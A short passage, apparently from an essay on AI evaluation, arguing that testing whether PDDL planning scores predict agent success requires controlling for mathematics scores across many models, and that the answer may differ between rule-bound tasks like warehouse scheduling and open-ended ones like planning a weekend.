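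A proper test would score twenty or thirty models on fresh PDDL tasks, mathematics and practical agent work, then check whether the PDDL score still helps to predict agent success once the mathematics score is known. A high correlation between PDDL scores and agent success would not be enough, because newer models do better at almost everything, and mathematics scores would probably correlate with agent success too. The result may also depend on the kind of agent work. Scheduling warehouse deliveries under fixed rules has much in common with a PDDL domain. Planning the parents' weekend depends mostly on things that no PDDL score measures.
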